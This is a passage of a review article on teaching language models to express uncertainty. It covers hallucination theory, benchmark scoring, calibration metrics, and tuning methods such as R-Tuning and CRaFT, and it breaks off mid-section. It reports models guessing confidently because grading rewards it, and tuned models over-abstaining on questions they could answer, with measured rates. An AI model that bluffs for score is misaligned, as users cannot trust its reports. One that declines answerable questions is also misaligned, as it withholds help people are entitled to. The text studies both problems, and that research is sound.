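# Teaching language models to express uncertainty: instruction tuning, calibration training, and their extension to images and charts

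## Why language models guess, and how expressed uncertainty is scored

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers call this first stage pre-training and its product a base model. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually begins with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example requests and responses, and continues with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. The assistant answers most questions fluently, including many it has no basis for answering, and its wrong answers tend to read just like its right ones. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Such answers lack epistemic humility, which is a model's disposition to signal uncertainty, or decline to answer, when it doesn't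 have the knowledge or evidence to answer correctly.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

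A model can deal with such a question in four ways. It can give a flat answer, such as "3 July". It can hedge, as in "possibly some time in autumn". It can attach a number, as in "3 July, 5% confident", which researchers call verbalised confidence. Or it can abstain by saying "I don't know". Abstention here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, not refusing a harmful request. A flat answer gives the user no warning that it may be wrong. A hedge does, but it is hard to score because nobody can say exactly how much doubt "possibly" expresses. A stated confidence is easy to score but can be awkward to read; Kalai and colleagues imagine a model announcing that it is 1/365 certain of a date. An abstention is clear, but the user loses whatever the model might have got right.

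Doubt about a birthday is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge or evidence, in this case a date that was not in the training text. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as with the next toss of a fair coin, or from ambiguity in the question. For example, a question about "phones" may mean mobile phones or landlines, a case that Kalai and colleagues mention but leave outside their theory. Training can reduce epistemic uncertainty by supplying the missing date, but it cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty. When a question is ambiguous, the model can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by asking. Teaching a model to express doubt changes how it responds to questions about facts it lacks, without necessarily supplying those facts.

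### Why training favours a guess

Some of the trouble starts in pre-training. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on a base model's errors by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and some erroneous (E). Build a test from them, half of it real text and half errors drawn at random from E. Now use the language model as the judge: it counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The judge's mistakes then put a floor under the writer's:

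writer's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

For birthdays the second term is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and their total probability in real text. Pre-training keeps δ small. If the model gave those statements too much total probability, scaling them all down would lower its training loss, and training tends to find such simple improvements. So when a model can't reliably tell valid statements from invalid ones, as with dates that follow no pattern, it will also make errors when it generates them.

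On arbitrary facts, a base model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to give wrong dates for at least 20% of birthdays. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The bound holds even if the training text contains many examples of "I don't know", but it applies only to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model uncalibrated. A program that uses a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

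Post-training could teach models to abstain, but ordinary post-training mostly teaches the opposite. Instruction data pair nearly every question with an answer. The people who write the answers know them or look them up, but can't tell which facts the model already knows. When the model doesn't know a fact, the example still trains it to give a specific, confident answer. Consistent with this, Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that a model's hallucination rate can fall at first and then rise during fine-tuning on new information.

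Grading adds its own pressure. Most benchmarks pay one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Let p be the model's chance of being right. Then:

expected score of a guess = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score of an abstention = 0

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining, even if that chance is 1 in 365, and a hopeless guess scores no worse. Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. Their argument depends mainly on how widely the field scores answers this way. They examined ten benchmarks that feature on influential leaderboards, including SWE-bench for programming and GPQA for graduate-level science, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, which grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its rubric could give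 "I don't know" a 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version by the same four authors, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and adds measurements. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made about 3.7 times as many errors. Subtracting one point for each error would reverse the order, with o4-mini scoring −56.2 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

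Reinforcement learning often uses the same one-or-zero scoring, so the incentive to guess can affect a model during training as well as the developers who choose between models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, has a related problem because it rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct.

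Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. With this "open rubric", the model can see the penalty for an error or the credit for abstaining, and can work out how sure it should be before answering. Explicit penalties for wrong answers can also serve as training rewards. In February 2026 they tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under plain accuracy, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61. With the rubric in the prompt and one point deducted for an error, it raised the same model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The safeguard also scored slightly higher when the rubric set no penalty, 0.73 against 0.71, but there the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so that comparison provides little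 evidence about abstention.

The main objection, which Kalai and colleagues concede, is that people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it has to be. A model could learn to follow a threshold in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation, where nobody states one. Their own results give some cause for worry, because the instruction alone did not make models cautious enough. Even when the prompt included the rubric, which deducted three or nine points per error, all four models without the safeguard answered so often that they scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained every time.

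It is also unclear how much of the problem grading explains. The calculation shows what a model that maximises benchmark scores would do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that benchmarks shape post-training strongly enough to matter, but does not measure this, and in a talk of the same title Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical". The 2026 experiments test which scoring rules favour a safeguard, not what developers do. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declines most SimpleQA questions and loses accuracy as a result, which is evidence against the strongest reading, that benchmark scores dictate what developers release. The incentive to guess looks real to me, but only as one influence on developers.

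### What a model can tell about its own knowledge

To abstain at the right moment, a model needs some internal signal of which questions it can answer correctly. The classic evidence for such a signal comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which the AI company Anthropic studied its own models, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of the tests used models without post-training.

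They began with multiple-choice questions and compared the probability that a model gave to each lettered option with how often that option was correct. The largest models were well calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% probability, for example, were right about 80% of the time. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt, but replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

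For open questions, they had the model propose an answer, then read it back and give a probability, P(True), that it was correct. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks, and did so better when the model was first given several of its own attempts at the question. The researchers also trained an extra output on the model to predict, from the question alone, the chance that the model would answer correctly. They call this P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia only, P(IK) still helped to tell which mathematics and coding problems the model could solve, but it was poorly calibrated on those tasks. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question.

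A model that can predict whether it will answer correctly might simply have learned which questions are hard for everyone, which would not be self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of about equal ability with different pre-training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, but swapping their training data had only a small effect. There is therefore good evidence that models have a usable signal, but weaker evidence that the signal is specific to the model itself. Either way, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* goes too far in claiming that models lack mechanisms to estimate what they don't know.

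Later training can distort a model's probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked miscalibrated, and that a single adjustment of temperature, a constant that flattens or sharpens all the model's probabilities, corrected most of the problem on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the best-known example, in a figure that Kalai and colleagues reprint. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

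Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to free-form answers. They asked a model each question many times and used a second model to reduce every response to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. They took the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models and base models that first reasoned step by step were not.

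Their explanation is similar to the argument about δ. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of its responses agree. It could lower its training loss by moving some probability away from the favoured answer. To do that, it must have an estimate of which answer it will give before it writes the first word. This is plausible for a one-word reply, but much less so for an answer that takes shape over a long chain of reasoning. Post-training also optimises something other than the loss that produced the calibration.

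These results all concern probabilities inside the model or frequencies over many samples, neither of which a user sees. A model can have a well-calibrated distribution over answers and still write "I'm certain" every time, so verbalised confidence must be trained and scored separately.

### Scoring a stated confidence

Three measures recur in this literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping answers with similar confidence. It is the average absolute difference between each group's mean confidence and the share of its answers that are correct, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence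 than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer received higher confidence than every wrong one.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It states a confidence of 0.9 for five answers, of which three are right, and 0.6 for the other five, of which three are also right. The 0.9 group has a gap of 0.3 and the 0.6 group a gap of zero, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, the 0.9 group contributes 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65 and the 0.6 group 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20, for an average of 2.85 / 10 = 0.285. AUROC compares each of the six correct answers with each of the four wrong ones. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 6 of the 24 pairs and the lower in 6, and the other 12 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.5.

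If the model instead states 0.6 for every answer, its ECE drops to zero, because 60% of the answers are right, and its AUROC stays at 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust. The table adds two more cases with the same six correct answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (three right), 0.6 for five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
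| 0.6 for all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 for five (four right), 0.4 for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 for five (four right), 0.98 for five (two right) | 0.385 | 0.386 | 0.71 |

In the third row, the model is calibrated and its confidence scores also help separate right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, the scores keep the same order but are all inflated. AUROC is unchanged because it depends only on their order, while ECE and the Brier score get much worse. Reporting only one of these measures can therefore hide a serious fault.

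The Brier score responds to both faults and, unlike ECE, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on q, and the second is smallest when q equals p. This property makes proper scoring rules natural candidates for training rewards.

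ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a model gives five answers at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.3, and gets three right in each set. Treating the sets as separate groups gives an ECE of 0.3. Combining them gives a mean confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while other researchers divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

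Kalai and colleagues make a more basic objection to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that answers every question correctly with 0% stated confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the highest possible calibration error. Calibration error measures whether the stated confidence is accurate, not whether the answer was worth giving.

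To apply these measures to hedges such as "probably", researchers must first convert the phrases into probabilities. Some work instead measures faithful calibration, which is how well the uncertainty a model expresses in words matches its internal uncertainty, regardless of the correct answer. A model that confidently gives the same wrong answer on every attempt can do well on this measure while failing all the others.

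### Scoring an abstention

The basic measures of abstention are the share of questions a model answers, often called coverage, and its accuracy on those questions. Neither is enough alone, because a model can score 100% on accuracy by answering one easy question in a thousand, or reach full coverage by answering everything, however often it is wrong.

In the SimpleQA figures from Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right, while the older o4-mini answered 97.4% and got 21% of those right. Accuracy over all questions, 16.0% for GPT-5-mini and 20.6% for o4-mini, doesn't show most of this difference.

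Neither measure shows whether the model declined the right questions. That requires the over-abstention rate, often called over-refusal, which is the share of questions the model declined among those it would have answered correctly. Measuring it means finding out what the model would have said, usually by making it answer. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini a second time with an instruction to make its best guess, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Being allowed to abstain therefore lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points out of a possible 21.8, which roughly implies an over-abstention rate of about 27%. The estimate is rough because it compares totals rather than individual questions, and because a model may answer the same question differently on a second run.

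The same 5.8 points look quite different as a share of the questions that GPT-5-mini declined. It declined 63.2% of all questions, and 5.8 points is only about 9% of that, so roughly nine in ten of its abstentions withheld an answer that would have been wrong. A user who wants as many correct answers as possible will care more about the earlier figure, while one who has to act on whatever the model asserts will care more about this one.

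## Instruction tuning that teaches a model to say "I don't know"

The most direct way to stop instruction tuning from teaching a model to guess is to change the data. Developers first ask the model the training questions and compare its answers with the correct ones. Where the model is wrong, they change the target response to an admission that it doesn't know. They then fine-tune the model on the mix of answers and admissions. Finally, they test it on new questions, counting both the errors it now avoids and the correct answers it loses.

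*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), by Katie Kang and colleagues, gives a reason to expect this tuning to work. When a fine-tuned model gets a question outside its knowledge, its answer tends to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. It tends to make up something specific and confident if those responses were specific and confident, and to admit ignorance if they did. To change how a model answers such questions, a developer therefore has to find the unfamiliar examples and rewrite their responses.

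### R-Tuning, step by step

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) developed a version, *R-Tuning*, that later papers use as their baseline. They started from Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B and from OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction (the numbers are parameters in billions). The model answers each training question once. Questions whose answers match the label go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. A single attempt is a rough test because a model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right, which puts them in the certain set.

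Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of rewriting the data. In the padding method, which they prefer, every question keeps its correct answer, followed by the prompt "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and then "I am sure" for questions classed as certain or "I am unsure" for those classed as uncertain. In the replacement method, questions classed as certain keep their answers, while uncertain ones get a phrase such as "The answer is unknown" instead.

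The model then trains on the standard loss for language models:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, and the loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each token given the ones before it. Zhang and colleagues compute the loss only on the answer and the statement of certainty, not on the question. The formula has no separate term for uncertainty, so the model learns to write "unsure" after some questions just as it learns any other text.

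Padding still trains the model to state facts it didn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues linked to hallucination, though now with a warning attached. The answer in a training example is also always correct, so no example has "unsure" after a wrong answer. The model has to learn to predict mainly from the question whether it is likely to know the answer, which is closer to the P(IK) of Kadavath and colleagues than to their P(True).

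At test time the model answers, reads the prompt about being sure, and completes "I am". The researchers combine the probabilities of the answer and the certainty statement into one confidence value. They then rank the answers by confidence and score the ranking by average precision (AP), which averages the precision at the position of each correct answer. If four answers are ranked right, wrong, right, wrong, the precision is 1 at the first correct answer and 2/3 at the second, so AP is 0.83. If both correct answers come first, AP is 1. When confidence is unrelated to correctness, AP stays close to accuracy, so a high score can reflect the model's knowledge of the subject as well as its ability to tell which of its answers are correct.

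The table gives AP in percent, with R-Tuning first and ordinary tuning second. ParaRel has short factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers trained on half of each dataset's domains and held out the other half as unfamiliar domains.

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
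| ParaRel, trained domains | 93.23 / 92.89 | 93.64 / 93.32 | 94.44 / 94.00 |
| ParaRel, unfamiliar domains | 69.41 / 68.42 | 74.61 / 78.08 | 77.30 / 64.12 |
| MMLU, trained domains | 24.96 / 24.19 | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.87 / 51.93 |
| MMLU, unfamiliar domains | 24.75 / 26.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |

R-Tuning scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, but most of the margins were small. Ordinary tuning did clearly better with LLaMA-7B on unfamiliar ParaRel domains, scoring 78.08 against 74.61. Five of the six gains on trained domains were under one point. The three large gains were all with LLaMA-13B, and two of them were large partly because ordinary tuning scored lower on the 13B model than on the 7B one. OpenLLaMA-3B's MMLU scores were about what guessing among four options would produce. Results were more consistent when the models were trained on five datasets at once. R-Tuning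 then scored higher both on average across those datasets and on HaluEval, a set of questions not used in training.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that finds the unknown questions without consulting the correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the spread of its answers gives an entropy:

u = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of responses that gave answer a. Suppose seven responses agree, two give a different answer and one gives a third. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. If all ten agree it is 0, and if all ten differ it is ln 10, about 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", and the other half "I am sure".

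This variant beat the original in eight of the twelve comparisons, including all six on ParaRel. Its weakness is that a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0, so it learns to say it is sure. The even split is also arbitrary, because it stays the same regardless of how much the model knows. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the variant also beat an ordinarily tuned model that measured its confidence by answering ten times at test time. But that baseline was weak, scoring below the ordinary tuning in the table in eight of the twelve comparisons.

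The replacement method shows more directly how abstention can reduce the number of correct answers. On trained ParaRel domains, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the questions and got 87.1% of those right, which is about 38% of all questions. After ordinary tuning, it answered every question and got 66.5% right. Much of this gap comes from discarding the labels on uncertain questions, since ordinary tuning had raised the model's accuracy from 41.5% to 66.5%. On MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B answered just 5.8% of the questions and got 22.0% of those right, against 21.1% for ordinary tuning on the full set, so it declined nearly everything without picking out the questions it could answer.

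R-Tuning looks much stronger on questions that nobody can answer because they contradict common sense or concern made-up things. One example is a question about the typical lifespan of the "Leogoteo", a made-up animal. The padded models declined between 87% and 99% of such questions, while ordinarily tuned models declined between 1% and 35%. But declining is always right on these sets, so a model that declines everything would score 100%.

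It is also unclear whether the model learns about its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues sorted the training questions into certain and uncertain sets based on other models' knowledge, yet GPT-3.5's answers also varied more on the uncertain set in 13 of 15 comparisons. From this, they conclude that the uncertain questions are intrinsically harder. A model could therefore do well by learning which questions are hard for language models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tried to rule out the same alternative explanation for P(IK).

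### Ten attempts instead of one

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten responses to each question instead of one. They trained Llama 2 Chat 13B, which had already been through post-training, on 8,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Their simplest method, Absolute, counts a question as known if at least one of the ten responses is correct. For known questions, the training target is one of the model's own correct responses, so training adds no new facts. For unknown questions, it is an apology for not being able to answer. Another method, Multisample, keeps all ten responses and replaces only the wrong ones with the apology. A question the model gets right nine times out of ten therefore appears in the data nine times with a correct answer and once with the apology, so the model can learn the proportion. Yang and colleagues also tested graded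 confidence labels, which are covered in the next section.

The prudence score is the share of questions the tuned model declines, out of those it didn't answer correctly before or after tuning. The over-conservativeness score is the share it declines out of those it answered correctly before tuning.

Prompting the model to admit ignorance, without any training, gave a prudence of 33.8% and an over-abstention rate of 12.5% on TriviaQA. Absolute improved prudence to 47.7% and over-abstention to 9.9%. Multisample reached a prudence of 67.7%, but its over-abstention rate, the share of previously correct questions it declined to answer, was 15.9%. On Non-AmbigQA, a set of clear questions from another dataset, Multisample's over-abstention rate rose to 24.4%, with a prudence of 64.7%. Yang and colleagues rank Multisample first because their honesty score gives the two measures equal weight. A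 user who minds losing about one correct answer in four would probably prefer Absolute, which lost 9.8% on Non-AmbigQA, though its prudence was only 31.0%.

They wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known, and collected 1,000 questions that it could answer. The model tuned with Multisample declined 86.2% of the unknowable questions and 9.4% of the known ones. The model tuned the ordinary way, on correct answers, declined none from either set, and its accuracy on the known questions fell from 100% to 87.7%. About a quarter of its training questions had answers that it could hardly have known, so the drop is consistent with Kang and colleagues' explanation. Multisample tuning had little effect on responses to general requests, such as summaries and creative writing, which GPT-4 rated 8.56 out of 10, compared with 8.62 before tuning.

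A model may not know an answer because the text or image it is given doesn't contain it, not only because it failed to memorise a fact. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang tune models in two stages to admit ignorance when a passage lacks the answer, and later work builds similar data from questions that an image can't answer.

### Questions about things that do not exist

R-Tuning and *Alignment for Honesty* must probe a particular model before training it, and the resulting labels are valid only for that model. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, avoid this by asking about things that no model should know. They argue that a model should learn how to recognise that it doesn't know something, whereas labels tied to particular facts teach it which facts it doesn't know.

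Their earlier benchmark, *HypoTermQA* (2024), tests models on both real and invented terms. GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 43.8% of the checks on invented terms and 5.3% of those on real ones. For the new work, they searched for each invented term on three search engines and in Dolma, a public corpus of pre-training text, and kept 676 of the original 909. A large Llama model wrote questions that combine invented and real terms, and then it, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 wrote responses. A response passed only if it mentioned both terms, acknowledged that the invented one doesn't exist, and didn't deny that the real one does. The resulting dataset, HypoTermInstruct, contains 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions on 20 topics. Some questions involve only real terms, so training also covers answering.

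The experiment isolates the effect of these data better than most. A control set combines 68,856 examples from seven standard instruction datasets. The experimental set is the same size, but 8,961 of its examples, about 13%, come from HypoTermInstruct. The researchers drew 100 random training configurations and used each to train base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, once on each set, for 800 runs in all. Every run used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The test questions covered topics and terms absent from training.

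The table gives the median change, in points, from adding HypoTermInstruct. The HypoTerm score measures how well a model handles invented terms, and FactScore checks the individual claims in longer texts.

| Model | HypoTerm score | FactScore | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
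| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

Gemma gained about 25 points on invented terms, and Llama gained about one or less. The HypoTerm questions have the same format as the training data, so FactScore is the better test of whether the habit carries over to ordinary facts. FactScore rose in all four cases, but by less than a point.

The side effects were also small. The drop in MMLU scores was statistically significant for two of the four models, and the drop in safety was significant for the two base versions. Llama's base version also became significantly worse at following instructions. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel expect later safety training to repair the damage, but they didn't test this. On questions about real terms, outright refusals rose by 0.10 to 1.84 points, but responses that ignored the terms fell by more, so the share of substantive answers rose.

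They attribute the difference between Gemma and Llama to where the training changed the weights. The new data mainly affected one component in Gemma, the output projection, but nearly all components in Llama. They also found an internal direction that separates real from invented terms and is almost perpendicular to the directions for knowledge and safety. They infer that a model can learn to say "I don't know" without losing its knowledge or safety training. The angles are weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway.

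An invented term is also an easier case than a missing fact, because the word itself is strange, whereas a question about a real person's birthday may contain nothing unfamiliar. The model is trained to deny that the term exists, which is a stronger claim than saying it doesn't recognise the term. A model trained this way might deny the existence of a medicine released after its pre-training ended.

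### Why tuned models decline too much

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for questions the model had usually got wrong. Its errors fell from 33.2% of questions to 13.2%, but its correct answers also fell, from 66.8% to 45.4%. They attribute the drop in correct answers to two conflicts between the labels and the model.

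Zhu and colleagues call one of them static conflict. Two questions, such as the birthplaces of two equally obscure footballers, can look almost the same to the model and still receive opposite labels because it happened to get one right and the other wrong. They compared the model's internal representations of the questions and found that a substial share of the "I don't know" questions closely resembled an answered one. Their mathematical explanation is that a tiny change in a representation can flip the model's answer from right to wrong, whereas its certainty changes smoothly. A model that can't distinguish two such questions will tend to treat them alike. In these experiments, the training mixtures held four "I don't know" examples for every answered one, which probably made the model more likely to decline both.

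The other is dynamic conflict, which arises because the labels record what the model could do before tuning, but tuning changes what it can do. To show this, the researchers briefly tuned the model on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, a step they call rehearsal, and then retested it. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had been below 0.5. Plain relabelling would still label those questions "I don't know". The figure overstates the problem somewhat because it counts any increase, however small. On TriviaQA the share was only about 12% to 23%, depending on the size of the rehearsal set.

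Faulty marking adds to the problem. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares ways of deciding whether a model's response matches the correct answer. On HaluEval, exact string matching agreed with a human judge 63% of the time, while a language model judge agreed 93% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B failed all five attempts on 67% of the questions when marked by exact matching, but on only 48% when marked by the language model judge. Exact matching would therefore attach "I don't know" to almost a fifth of all the questions even though Llama can sometimes answer them.

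### Remedies and their price

CRaFT, the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose, selects the training examples more carefully. It starts with rehearsal and discards every unknown question on which the model improved, because the question's label is becoming outdated. It then ranks the remaining questions by certainty, which for open questions is the similarity among the model's ten answers. It keeps the answers to the known questions with the highest certainty, labels the unknown questions with the lowest certainty "I don't know", and drops the rest. The original model then trains on the selected examples. Questions that the model consistently gets wrong therefore tend to be dropped, although those are the errors a user would find hardest to notice.

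The table shows the percentages of questions that Llama 3 8B Instruct answered correctly and incorrectly. The model declined to answer the rest. Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was not used in training.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 66.8 / 33.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
| Prompt allowing "I don't know" | 50.0 / 17.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 31.1 / 38.6 |
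| Plain relabelling | 63.9 / 21.6 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

Zhu and colleagues summarise such results in a Truthful Helpfulness Score, which simplifies to:

score = correct − wrong × (original correct / original wrong)

On MMLU, the original ratio of correct answers to errors is 66.8 to 33.1, so each error cancels about two correct answers. CRaFT scored 34.0 on this test, compared with 20.4 for plain relabelling. It also scored higher than plain relabelling on the other seven combinations of model and test set, sometimes by very little.

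Yet in seven of the eight cases, CRaFT gave fewer correct answers and abstained more than plain relabelling, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a way to reduce over-abstention. On MMLU, its error rate was 12.0 points lower, but its rate of correct answers was also 10.6 points lower, so nearly half of its extra abstentions replaced correct answers. That trade is good if avoiding an error matters twice as much as giving a correct answer, but poor if the two matter equally. A version that used certainty without the rehearsal filter gave more correct answers on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but it also made more errors.

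On Natural Questions, a prompt that simply allowed the model to say "I don't know" scored 5.0, while CRaFT scored 0.4 and plain relabelling scored −0.1. With the older Llama 2 7B Chat, CRaFT scored higher than the prompt, 6.5 to 4.8. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), which proposes reinforcement learning instead, also reports that supervised tuning for honesty often generalises poorly.

Another option is to leave unfamiliar material out of the training data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies fine-tuning only on "knowledge-aligned" examples, in which the base model already knows every claim. This avoids encouraging the model to invent facts, but it doesn't teach the model to decline. Filtering also doesn't reliably improve the answers. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, an earlier filtering method answered 29.5% of HaluEval questions correctly, against 31.0% for ordinary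 tuning, and 17.2% of medical exam questions, against 20.4%. It did slightly better than ordinary tuning on SciQ's science questions, with 63.9% against 62.7%.

That paper's own method keeps all the examples but weights them. The model answers each question five times, and the share of correct responses is the question's knowledge score, K. The method then weights the question's loss by (5K + 1)/6, so a question the model always gets right counts six times as much as one it never gets right. Only questions with a score of zero receive an "I don't know" token, placed after the correct answer. This worked better than placing the token at the start or using it in place of the answer, apparently because the model can then base the token on an answer it has mostly written.

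With R-Tuning, 50.2% of the model's correct answers on HaluEval came with an unnecessary "I don't know". The weighted method cut this rate to 11.4%, and cut the rate on SciQ from 44.4% to 3.7%, with little change in accuracy. On SelfAware, which was not part of training, the rate fell from 70.7% to 17.1%. The better labels account for most of the improvement on HaluEval, since the same method with equal weights already lowered the rate to 22.3%.

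The token also became rarer on wrong answers. The published accuracy and precision figures imply that R-Tuning flagged about 90% of the model's errors on HaluEval and 74% on SciQ, while the weighted method flagged about 56% and 22%. The weighted model separates right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, but much of the fall in needless warnings comes from giving fewer warnings overall.

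## Fine-tuning a model to state how sure it is

Training a model to say "I don't know" sorts questions into those it should answer and those it should decline, and a question it gets right 40% of the time fits neither group. A model trained to state its confidence always answers and adds a number or a phrase for how sure it is, so the user can decide whether 40% is good enough. The training resembles that for abstention. Developers collect the model's answers, attach a confidence to each one and fine-tune the model on the result. Choosing the confidence is hard because no dataset records how sure a given model should be. Developers have based it on the model's accuracy on similar questions, on whether the particular answer was right, and on how often the model repeats the answer when asked again, and the choice affects what "80%" means when the trained model states it.

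### Accuracy on a type of question

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to answer arithmetic questions and then state its confidence in each answer. GPT-3's strengths in arithmetic are unlike a person's, so it could not do well just by copying how people express doubt. The test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, most of which have subtasks that differ in the number of digits or the way the numbers are written.

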